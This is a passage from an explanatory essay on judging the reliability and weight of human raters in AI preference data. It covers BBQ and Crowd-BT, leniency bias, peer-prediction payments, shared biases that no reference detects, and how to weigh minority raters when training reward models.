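new λ_i = (sum of γ over i's wins + 4)/(Σ_j N_ij/(λ_i + λ_j) + 0.1)

where N_ij is the total weight of all votes between i and j. The constants 9, 10, 4 and 0.1 come from the researchers' prior assumptions, which keep estimates based on a few votes from becoming extreme. The method repeats these steps until no score changes by more than one point on an Elo-type scale. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, whereas Crowd-BT's fitting method has no such guarantee.

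If the model is correct, giving upsets less weight removes only the expected share of coin flips, so it doesn't make favourites win every time, as the vote filter did. In the example, the favourite gets 86% of the rater's votes, each with a weight of 0.884, and 0.86 × 0.884 = 0.76. The other item gets 14%, each with a weight of 0.286, and 0.14 × 0.286 = 0.04. The favourite's share of the weighted votes is therefore 0.76/0.80, or 95%, which is the correct share.

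### How much BBQ improves rankings

Aczel and colleagues tested the method on two sets of chatbot comparisons and several sets of image comparisons. IHQ, the set they collected themselves, compares 28 image-compression models. Some of its raters had passed tests of their eyesight and screen, and others had not. For every dataset, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of raters and counted how often each method put the same item first as a reference ranking did:

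| Dataset | Raters | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (chatbots) | 1,977 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench (chatbots) | 65 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WD (images) | 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| HiFiC (images) | 20 | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| ConHa (images) | 40 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| IHQ, all raters | 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| IHQ, screened | 50 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
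| IHQ, unscreened | 62 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

BBQ helped most on the smaller image datasets, especially when they included unscreened raters. It made little difference when the raters were uniformly good, and it improved the chatbot results by about one point at most. The overall ranking of items also hardly changed. On the full IHQ data, the rankings from BBQ and plain Bradley-Terry both had a correlation of 0.921 with the reference ranking.

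The largest gains also depend on the choice of prior. In the paper's appendix, a stronger prior pulls the items' scores closer together, and plain Bradley-Terry then finds the IHQ leader at least 99.5% of the time. On ConHa, the same change raises the rate of finding the leader to between 70% and 73%. The stronger prior slightly worsens the overall ranking, but it provides much of BBQ's improvement in finding the leader without estimating anything about the raters.

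For four of the datasets, the results measure agreement with the ranking from the complete data, so they show stability rather than accuracy. Aczel and Theis did the research while working for Mabyduck, a company that offers rankings and rater-quality evaluation based on this kind of model. Mabyduck also paid for the IHQ study. Aczel and Theis disclose both facts and have released the IHQ data.

Aczel and colleagues also report that raters who agree more with the final ranking get higher quality estimates, with a correlation of 0.72 among unscreened raters. They treat this as validation, but the method already raises a rater's quality estimate for agreeing with the ranking. Checking the estimates against separate gold questions would be a stronger test.

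### Severity, leniency and taste

A rater's scores can mislead even if the rater is careful and consistent. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of a lenient reviewer who always scores between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who never scores above 0.4. If each reviews a different conference paper, the paper given to the lenient reviewer always gets the higher score, even if it is worse.

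Comparisons by the same person remove this problem. Let rater k's score for an answer be its quality r, plus a personal leniency b_k, plus a taste t_k for each unit of length L:

score = r + b_k + t_k L

When k compares two answers, the difference is

(r_1 - r_2) + t_k(L_1 - L_2)

Leniency cancels out because k adds the same amount to both scores. The preference for longer answers remains, unless the two answers are equally long. More generally, a rater can use the scale in any way without changing which answer comes first, as long as better answers always get higher scores. Ben would prefer the padded answer about rice whether he scored leniently or strictly.

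An organiser can try to correct scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, this raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28. They point out that pairwise choices have no similar correction, so personal biases that affect which translation a rater prefers stay in the data.

The correction can also do harm. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who helped run a major machine learning conference in 2012 and found normalising reviewers' scores "significantly harmful". A likely reason is that each reviewer sees only a few papers. A reviewer who gives low scores to three weak papers looks strict, and the correction then raises those papers' scores.

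Wang and Shah prove that people's scores can contain useful information beyond their order, even without assumptions about how people use a scale and even if each person scores a single item. Many researchers have concluded that only the order is useful without such assumptions. Suppose one paper deserves a 5 and another a 4. A lenient reviewer adds three points and a strict one subtracts two, and the organiser assigns the papers at random. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 8 and the worse one scores 2. Otherwise, the better paper scores 3 and the worse one 7. Choosing the paper with the higher score is therefore no better than chance.

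However, the gap is six points when the higher score is right and only four when it is wrong. Wang and Shah's rule uses this by choosing the higher score with probability

(1 + w)/2, where w = gap/(1 + gap)

The rule is right 93% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, an average of 51.4%. Its average is always better than a coin toss, but sometimes only slightly. Wang and Shah also limit their argument to tasks such as peer review, where people take time over their scores. They note that comparisons are often easier and faster for quick crowdsourced tasks.

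Correcting for differences in leniency can also discard a real opinion. A clinician who gives four of five possible treatments a low score may be a strict scorer, or may think that only one of them is safe. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* converts its clinicians' scores into comparisons to remove differences in how they used the scale, although it considers much of the variation in strictness legitimate. Comparisons keep the order of the treatments but lose the judgment that four are unsafe.

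### The data these methods need

To estimate reliability, an organiser has to know which ratings came from the same person. An anonymous code for each rater is enough. Gold questions also need these codes, since a score on them is useful only if the organiser can connect it to the rater's other work.

Raters' work also has to overlap. Dawid and Skene's procedure needs several people to judge the same items, which the InstructGPT team mostly avoided to save money. Bradley-Terry methods can work with less overlap on a leaderboard, because voters who write different prompts may still compare the same models. In a reward-model dataset, raters often share neither items nor models, so disagreements between them never show up.

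Finally, each rater has to supply enough votes. With 100 shared items, each agreement rate in the three-rater example would have a margin of error of about 10 points, too large to distinguish 58% from 52%. Aczel and colleagues found that BBQ did no better than plain Bradley-Terry when there were few raters or few comparisons per rater. They suggest that Crowd-BT performed poorly on the full IHQ data because raters made fewer than 40 comparisons each.

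Most participants in Scale AI's Showdown have voted at most three times. Suppose BBQ starts with a quality of 0.8 for someone with three votes. Its next estimate is 0.90 if all three votes go to 95% favourites, and 0.76 if all three go against them. Most of the estimate still comes from the prior, so it is weak evidence of that person's reliability.

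## What rating the raters cannot detect

Collecting more votes from each rater makes a meta-rating more precise, but some biases stay hidden however many votes there are. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A meta-rating needs a reference, meaning something to compare the rater's answers with.
2. The available references are the consensus of other raters, known answers, the rater's own past answers, a second reviewer's judgment, and later outcomes.
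3. Each of these references misses some kind of bias.

It follows that no single reference is enough. A combination could still catch everything, unless some bias escapes all five.

### Testing the premises

An organiser can detect signs of carelessness without comparing a rater's choices with anything, for example when someone judges two long answers in two seconds. This seems to be a counterexample to the first premise, but speed doesn't show which way a rater leans.

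The premise has theoretical support in the case of bias. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. The paper shows that behaviour alone can't determine how much of a choice comes from the agent's goals and how much from errors in pursuing them. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't solve the problem. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve it either, because some of the explanations that remain would lead to badly wrong decisions. The observer has to add an assumption about what counts as an error.

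A rater who always picks the longer answer may want length itself, or may want accuracy and take length as a sign of it, and the votes are the same either way. An organiser who calls those votes biased has assumed that length isn't part of quality.

Raters' preference for a padded answer is evidence of bias only if the organiser already knows that the padding adds nothing. An experiment that tests for this preference therefore relies on a known answer, so it is not a sixth reference and does not contradict the second premise.

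The third premise holds for each reference in a different way:

| Reference | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Raters who differ from the pool | A bias the pool shares |
| Known answers | Mistakes on questions with a certain answer | Bias on questions without one |
| The rater's own past answers | Random or drifting choices | A stable bias |
| A second reviewer | Mistakes the reviewer recognises | A bias the reviewer shares |
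| Later outcomes | Advice that fails when someone follows it | Harm that nobody traces back to the answer |

Gold questions can also share a rater's bias. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to find gold questions. If that model favours long answers, the longer answer will win in most of the pairs it scores with the most confidence, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. An expert who checks the questions one at a time may find nothing wrong, because the longer answer may really be better in each pair.

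### Two rankings that fit the same votes

Consensus is the only reference available when an organiser has nothing but a log of votes. Crowd-BT shows what such a log leaves open. With d for the difference between two items' scores and h_k for rater k's reliability, its formula is

P(k prefers i to j) = h_k F(d) + (1 - h_k) F(-d)

Now reverse every score difference and replace each h_k with 1 - h_k. The formula becomes

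(1 - h_k) F(-d) + h_k F(d)

These are the same two terms in the opposite order. Every vote has the same probability as before, so the likelihood (the probability of all the votes together) doesn't change.

For example, suppose i would win 64% of the time in the ordinary model. A rater with an h of 0.8 then picks i 58.4% of the time, because 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 36% = 58.4%. In the reversed version, i would win 36% of the time and the rater's h is 0.2, which gives 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 64%, the same 58.4%. The first solution ranks the best AI model first and treats most raters as reliable, while the second ranks it last and treats most raters as reversed. Both fit the votes equally well, however many votes are collected.

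The method must therefore assume that most raters are reliable. Aczel and colleagues build this assumption into BBQ by ruling out reversed raters. It is usually safe, because most people know which button means "better". It could fail if many raters misread an instruction, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they were asked to provoke harmful answers but choose the less harmful one.

A single clear gold question can distinguish raters who are right 80% of the time from raters who are right 20% of the time. If 16 of 20 independent raters answer it correctly, that result is about 17 million times as likely at the 80% rate as at the 20% rate.

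### A bias that every rater shares

Knowing that raters are not reversed doesn't show whether they reward length. Once leniency has cancelled out, rater k's choice depends on the answers' quality r, their length L and the rater's taste for length t_k:

(r_i - r_j) + t_k(L_i - L_j)

Choose any number c, add cL to the quality of every answer, and subtract c from every rater's taste. The comparison becomes

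(r_i + cL_i) - (r_j + cL_j) + (t_k - c)(L_i - L_j)

The terms with c cancel, so the model fits the votes equally well for every value of c. Subtracting c from two raters' tastes for length leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the votes can show that one taste is 0.2 higher than the other, but not whether the two are 0.2 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.3. Without further assumptions, the ratings alone give an estimate of a rater's bias only relative to other raters.

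If all raters have the same taste β for length, setting c to β gives each answer the merged score r + βL and every rater a bias of zero. Crowd-BT has no term for length, so it reaches the same solution, and all the raters look reliable.

A rater who ignores length will then look unreliable. Suppose Eva is the only such rater, and she judges pairs in which the shorter answer is better by 0.575, but the other raters' preference for length adds 1.15 to the longer answer's score. The others see the longer answer as ahead by 0.575 and choose it 64% of the time. Eva chooses it 36% of the time, which gives her an h of exactly 0. If all her pairs were like this, Crowd-BT would classify the only unbiased rater as reversed and count her votes for the shorter answer as votes for the longer one.

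Style control uses votes to estimate how much raters favor longer answers, but it assumes that a model's quality stays the same when its answers get longer.

### A reliable rater with minority views

Scoring raters by their agreement with the majority can also hide a good rater who disagrees about values. Suppose a woman rates 200 items. Half are factual, and the majority gets them right, while the other half are contested questions of taste or value. She gets every factual item right but differs from the majority on every contested one, so she agrees with the majority on only half the items.

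A method that treats the majority's answers as correct will estimate her accuracy at 50%. If it weights votes by the logarithm of the odds that a rater is right, her weight is

log(accuracy/(1 - accuracy)) = log(0.5/0.5) = 0

Her views on the contested items disappear, and so do her 100 correct factual votes.

Another rater is right on 80% of the factual items and sides with the majority on 95% of the contested ones. His estimated accuracy is 87.5%, which gives him a weight of log 7, or 1.95. If the two disagree about a difficult fact, the method chooses his answer, although she is the better judge of facts. If 60% of the items were contested, her estimated accuracy would be 40% and her weight -0.41, so her correct factual answers would count as evidence against the truth.

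Estimating accuracy separately for factual and contested items would stop a rater's votes on contested items from reducing the weight of her factual votes, but the organiser would need to know which items are which. An evenly split vote may come from a clash of values or from a difficult fact. A 95-to-5 split looks like an easy fact that a few people got wrong, even if the 5% hold a considered opinion.

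A rater may also disagree because she reads the question differently, rather than because she holds different values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a real difference in values may justify personalising the model, but a difference in interpretation is a reason to improve the question.

Annotators whose answers researchers accept as valid also differ in stable ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analysed four people's judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Agreement between any two of them was only 0.31 to 0.41 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, allows for chance. One annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" more often. Scoring them against the majority would treat these habits as errors.

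### Paying for honesty without known answers

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for questions without known answers. The organiser pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, and designs the payments so that each person earns the most by answering honestly if everyone else does.

Paying people for giving the same answer can discourage them from reporting what they know. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of people who are rewarded when their labels for a photo match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because others are unlikely to know the species. The original peer-prediction rule, from 2005, instead treats a person's answer as a prediction of what someone else will say, and pays for the accuracy of that prediction. To use it, the organiser has to know in advance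 how likely each answer is and how people revise their expectations after forming a judgment.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, adapted the idea to pairwise comparisons, including those that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let s be 1 if a rater prefers the first answer of a pair and -1 otherwise. Rater i compares A with B. The organiser picks a third answer, C, and finds one rater, j, who compared C with B and another, k, who compared C with A. Rater i receives

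s_i s_j - s_i s_k

If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. Suppose C beats B 70% of the time and A 40% of the time. The average of s_j is then 0.4 and the average of s_k is -0.2. On average, a vote for A earns 0.6, a vote for B loses 0.6, and a random click earns nothing, and the organiser doesn't need to know which answer is better to pay these amounts.

If all the raters reverse their votes, every s changes sign but the products stay the same, so everyone earns as much as before. Chen, Feng and Yu cite a proof that no payment rule can pay raters more for honesty than they would earn if they all relabelled their answers, unless the organiser knows something about which answers to expect. Crowd-BT has the same symmetry.

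The rule doesn't remove a shared bias either. Suppose B is worse than A but longer, and the other raters prefer it for that reason. C now beats B 40% of the time and A 70% of the time. If Eva votes honestly for A, she loses 0.6 on average, but she could gain 0.6 by voting for B. The rule rewards raters for reporting their real opinion as long as their peers tend to share it, whether or not that opinion is correct.

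*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for people who rank several items. The rule pays a rater for each pair of items that a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. The paper proves that each rater does best by being honest if the others are honest and three conditions hold: the items look alike beforehand, raters' errors don't depend on which item is which, and each rater's impression tends towards the true order. Honesty then improves the whole range of possible payments as well as the average, so it also suits raters who dislike risk.

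If raters share a preference for longer answers, the last condition fails when the longer answer is worse. Experiments on simulated rankings and on a dataset of sushi preferences supported the method, but they didn't test how people respond to the payments.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of other people will give each answer? Part of a person's score depends on how accurately they predict the shares. The other part is

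log(actual share who gave your answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. This rewards answers that are more common than people expected. Suppose 20% of raters report a factual error in an AI answer, but on average raters predicted that only 10% would. Reporting the error scores log 2, or 0.69, while reporting no error scores log(0.8/0.9), or -0.12. People who have found an error tend to expect more others to find it than people who haven't, so an honest report is likely to be more common than the group as a whole predicted.

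A knowledgeable minority can therefore earn more than a mistaken majority, which is impossible when the organiser pays for agreement with the majority. But this only works if someone notices the error. If a confident tone fools everyone, all the raters report no error and expect others to do the same, so the scores don't reveal the problem. They don't reveal a shared taste either. If 90% of raters prefer the longer answer and predict that 90% will, choosing it scores log(0.9/0.9), which is zero.

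The method also needs many people to answer each question. If one person in 16 gives a particular answer, a group of fewer than 16 is hardly large enough to compare that answer's actual share with its predicted share. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and found only limited, generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. In the first test of peer prediction, participants soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and people on fixed pay were more truthful. But the game made coordination easy and honest answers took no effort. Both conditions favored fixed pay, which might do less well in real rating work.

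In most tests of the truth serum, participants learn that honesty will maximise their reward, but not how the scoring works. In one experiment, people who gave away real earnings donated 44% of them. People who were only asked what they would give said 77%, or 47% if they were told that honest answers paid best. But such a promise helps only with people who would otherwise be less than honest. Ben honestly takes length as a sign of effort, so the promise gives him no reason to change his ratings.

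### Coordinating on what is easy to see

Paying raters for agreement can make them less careful. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students who grade each other's essays can see length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. Students can easily agree by relying on these cues, even though the cues may have little to do with quality.

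Suppose careful raters agree with each other on 80% of items, and raters who go only by length agree on all of them. Some payment rules subtract the agreement expected by chance, which is 50% if the two verdicts are equally common. Under such a rule, careful raters earn 0.30 per item and have to read the answers, while raters who go by length earn 0.50 without reading them.

Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can guarantee that careful, honest reports will pay best if it uses only the raters' reports and requires no advance knowledge of how their impressions are distributed. This is because such a rule can't distinguish the information the organiser wants from an irrelevant cue that raters also share.

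### A second reviewer, human or AI

Adding a reviewer helps most when their errors are independent of the rater's. Suppose each of them misses 20% of factual errors. If they do so independently, both miss 4%, and a third person reduces this to 0.8%. But suppose half of the errors each person misses are stated so confidently that everyone misses them. Two people then miss about 11%, three miss about 10%, and adding more people can't reduce the figure below 10%.

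*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) combined AI and human review to check its annotators' work. The 599 annotators compared messages that AI agents had written for users, such as an email requesting a grant. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better message and explained their choice. An AI judge then scored how specific each explanation was and flagged poor ones. The researchers reviewed annotators with many flags and, when they confirmed a problem, removed all of that annotator's work.

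This check is good at finding annotators who write only "A is better", but specificity is a poor measure of judgment. An annotator who explains unusual ideas about privacy in detail may look better than a careful annotator who writes briefly. Human review gives the careful annotator some protection, but only if the reviewers don't also take detail as a sign of care.

Pooling explanations reveals more about a rater's habits. When Chen, Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four annotators had written an explanation, it was right 57% of the time on single annotations and 96% on averages of 50. An auditor who reads one or two explanations per person will therefore miss most stable habits. Even 50 explanations show only that someone reasons in a recognisable way, not that they reason badly. The classifier also only had to tell four known people apart, which is much easier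 than picking one biased rater out of hundreds.

Tamber and colleagues also provide evidence on whether AI judges could replace human reviewers. They labelled 60 messages themselves and measured how well others' judgments of leaks matched these labels:

| Who judged the leaks | Cohen's kappa with the researchers' labels |
|---|---|
| AI judges alone (average of four) | 0.45 |
| AI judges shown annotations of the other message in the pair | 0.54 |
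| AI judges shown annotations of both messages | 0.59 |
| Majority of the human annotators | 0.62 |

The human majority matched the labels best except on omissions, where AI judges that saw the annotations of both messages had a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the human majority. With only 60 messages, small differences are uncertain. On these figures, an AI auditor that overruled annotators on leaks without seeing their reasons would often replace a better judgment with a worse one.

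Annotations also made the AI judges agree with each other more, raising their average kappa on leaks from 0.47 to 0.71. This gain is weak evidence of accuracy, because judges who read the same notes would probably agree more even if the notes were wrong. Their agreement with the researchers' labels rose less.

The human annotators couldn't correct every mistake by the AI judges either. Three models screened the messages first, and a pair reached the annotators only if all three models found a leak in at least one of its messages. If any one of the models misses a kind of leak, the annotators never see pairs in which it is the only leak.

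### Who reviews the reviewers

A reviewer's judgments are ratings too, so someone could ask for a meta-rating of the reviewer, and then of whoever provides it. The best reply is that this regress can stop at tasks whose results people can check without relying on taste, such as whether a program passes its tests or a forecast comes true. Lehmann notes that verification can be rare. Honesty remains the best strategy for a person who cares only about average pay if there is some chance that the organiser will later check an answer and pay for its accuracy.

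Gao and colleagues describe one proposal that arranges students in a tree. Trusted evaluators check the students at the top, and students in each lower layer are paid for agreeing with the layer above, which gives them a reason to grade honestly if that layer does. In Gao and colleagues' own, simpler scheme, a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random share of the items. Students earn a reward for agreeing with those grades and a fixed payment for the other items.

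Suppose a match with the evaluator pays $1, and raters value the effort of careful reading at 10 cents per item. Careful raters match 90% of the time, and raters who go by length match 50% of the time. Careful reading therefore earns an average of 40 cents more on each checked item, so checking a quarter of the items is enough to cover the effort. If the organiser also pays for agreement on the unchecked items, using the rule that subtracts chance, going by length earns 20 cents more than careful reading on each unchecked item, and the organiser has to check half of the items. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for all the suitable peer-prediction rules they knew of, and report that their scheme worked well over three years in a large class.

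Methods that check raters against trusted evaluators assume that the evaluators may make random mistakes but have no bias. In peer grading, if the teaching assistants reward length, students will learn to reward it too. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem and can be used to measure even a bias that all raters share. Suppose an organiser has pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and raters choose the incorrect one 30% of the time when it is longer and 10% of the time when it is shorter. The log-odds of choosing it are -0.85 and -2.20. Half the difference, about 0.67 or 117 Elo points, is the advantage raters give to length.

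The organiser still has to assume that this bias carries over to other tasks. People who are fooled by a long wrong answer in chemistry may still prefer short condolence letters. Outcomes, too, can settle only some disagreements. A user can report a week later that some advice failed, but no later event will show whether Dev or his neighbour was right about how much to say about cooked rice.

A bias can therefore go undetected by all five references if the raters, the reviewers and the people who write the answer key share it and no outcome contradicts it. If the target population also shares it, and would keep it after learning everything relevant, it is hard to say why we should call it a bias rather than a preference.

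## Choosing how much each rater should count

Raters can disagree without making mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. When raters differ for good reasons, an organiser can't weight them by who is right and has to decide whose judgment matters.

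### Reliability, representation and protection

An organiser may weight raters by their reliability to reduce noise, or by their group's share of the target population to make the ratings representative, as post-stratification does. The organiser may also want to protect a minority from a model that suits everyone else, and these aims can conflict.

Suppose a pool has 90 raters from group X and 10 from group Y, but Y makes up 20% of the target population. Post-stratification gives each Y rater 2.25 times the weight of an X rater. Suppose also that X raters are estimated to be 90% accurate and Y raters only 70%, perhaps because Y raters are working in their second language. Weighting by the log-odds of accuracy gives each X rater a weight of 2.20 and each Y rater 0.85, so a Y rater counts about 0.39 times as much as an X rater. If the organiser multiplies the two weights, Y ends up with 9%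 of the total, slightly less than the 10% it would have with no weighting.

The organiser can avoid this by comparing reliability only within each group, then scaling each group's total weight to its share of the population. A careless member of Y then counts for less than a careful one, but Y keeps its 20%. Y still loses whenever X is united against it. Preventing that would require giving Y more than its proportional share, so proportional representation conflicts with protecting Y even when every rater is perfectly reliable.

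### What equal weights do

Counting every vote equally is also a choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the training data leaves out something that affects the ratings, such as who the rater is, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers.

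Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each cell shows how often the answer in the row beats the one in the column:

| | A | B | C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both of its rivals by 60 to 40, but B has more wins in total, so the fitted model ranks B first, 53 Elo points ahead of A. The model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but B actually wins 40% of the time. Without C, A leads B by 70 points.

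The reason is that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's predicted total of wins equal to its actual total:

Σ_j σ(s_i - s_j) = Σ_j (share of raters who prefer i to j)

The left side rises with an answer's score, so the answer with the most wins must have the highest score. The proof assumes that votes are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and each answer's score can take any value. A real reward model computes scores from text, so it follows the rule only approximately.

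B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. But the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. By showing raters a weak third answer, a developer can change which of the other two the model learns to prefer.

Weighting raters equally also leaves out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit by one unit for each of the 80% with high incomes and raises it by ten units for each of the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2 units, but users would vote 80 to 20 against including it.

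Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if it means catering to people with extreme views.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min methods ignore group size and choose the model whose worst-served group does best. For example, one model might give a 90% majority a benefit of 90 and the minority 20, while another gives both groups 50. The first has the higher average (83 against 50), but max-min picks the second because its worst-served group gets 50 instead of 20.

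Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this rule to language models. Their method groups raters by their choices, so it doesn't need demographic labels, which are a crude guide to taste. Researchers must choose the number of groups in advance, and the method starts with one reward model for each. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains the reward models on their new groups, and repeats. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

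The researchers tested it with GPT-4 playing the raters. They first trained a single reward model on mixtures of two groups with different tastes and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

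With a 10-to-1 mix, predictions of the minority's choices were less accurate than a coin toss. In a test with the same two groups, GPT-4 judged the max-min model better than the model it started from 57.5% of the time by the majority's taste and 60.0% by the minority's. Ordinary training on the 10-to-1 mix scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But the researchers appear to have trained the max-min model on an even mix, and ordinary training on an even mix scored 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain the remaining gap.

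Another of their experiments shows that max-min works best when the groups' preferences are compatible. One simulated group wanted positive film reviews, the other wanted short ones, and neither cared much about what the other wanted. Max-min training produced short, positive reviews that suited both groups, but no method could have suited both if one group's gain had been the other's loss.

Max-min also requires comparing benefits between groups, and pairwise choices don't show how to do that. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. In the Pell Grant example, the same votes can therefore lead to opposite results. If everyone starts at zero without the information, including it puts high-income students at -1, so max-min excludes it. If low-income students instead start at -10 because they are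 missing something they need, max-min includes it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, remove the arbitrary constant by measuring each person's benefit against a model that picks between answers at random. They then maximise average benefit while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. This works out as weighted voting, in which the weight of person n is

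w_n + η_n

Here w_n is the ordinary weight, and η_n is zero unless the person would otherwise fall below the floor. Max-min is the special case with the highest floor that everyone can reach.

They tested floors on the choices of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Without a floor, some annotators did worse than they would have under the random model. The floors prevented this, but the average benefit fell as the floor rose. A small number of annotators caused most of that decline, and including them made the result worse for everyone else.

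Those few people may have unusual but considered values, or they may have rated carelessly. The method estimates each person's tastes from their choices, so a floor for every individual can protect errors as firmly as values.

### Answers that opposed groups accept

Other rules favour answers that opposed groups both approve of. A simple version multiplies the groups' approval rates. Suppose one group makes up 80% of raters and another makes up the remaining 20%. One answer has 90% approval in the larger group and 10% in the smaller, while a second answer has 60% in both. The first has the higher average approval, 74% to 60%, but the second has the higher product, 0.36 to 0.09.

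Multiplying the two groups' acceptance rates favours answers that both groups accept, but it can also favour vague ones. If 95% of one group and 20% of the other accept a true statement, it scores 0.19, while a vague answer that 60% of each group accept scores 0.36. The score also depends on how the organiser divides the raters, and raters outside the two opposed groups have no effect on it. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a 2023 consensus-based proposal by Ovadya and warn that the approach might under-represent marginalised groups.

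When an organiser needs a single decision, Xu and colleagues suggest recording the dissent beside it, as courts do when judges disagree. They also cite a 2024 study in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by combining their written views into a shared statement.

### Predicting the spread of judgments

A reward model can keep some of the disagreement if it predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version of the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a spread τ, and predicts

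P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A - μ_B)/√(τ_A² + τ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, A wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. Another version, the categorical one, gives a probability to each of a set of possible scores.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without giving the model the task each label came from. In the version with means and spreads, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, which showed that the model was missing information.

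The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined, ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
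| Combined, categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined, categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the level that an answer has only a 1% chance of scoring below. It penalises answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by another, such as a helpful answer to a harmful request. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since the categorical model did worse than ordinary training until the researchers used the cautious score.

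A wide spread can still come from noise or legitimate disagreement. The cautious score may also rule out an answer that a minority badly needs, because others dislike it.

An alternative is to train several reward functions so that the share scoring an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, about 60% of the functions should score A higher. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that the number of functions needed depends on the error allowed rather than on the number of raters. Halving the allowed error roughly doubles the number of functions. The proof shows that such a set exists, but finding a set that matches the raters perfectly is computationally hard.

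### A reward model for each person

Personalised reward models learn each user's tastes separately, so they don't have to compromise between users. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, give a reason to expect this to work better than pooling everyone's choices. If one person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on enough of them recovers that person's relative preference for every answer. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that the same training could have trouble with a group of people who hold diverse views.

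It is hard to learn how much weight a person gives to each feature of an answer, because one person makes few choices and two answers can differ in thousands of ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) reduce this problem in *From Weights to Words* by learning each person's weights on a small set of readable features. This improved predictions of new choices in experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films.

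Personalisation can reinforce a user's existing views. Suppose half of users choose the left-leaning answer 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 20% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled choices favours neither answer, because the overall split is even. Separate models give the answer each user's side prefers a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and training then pushes each chatbot further towards what its user already believes.

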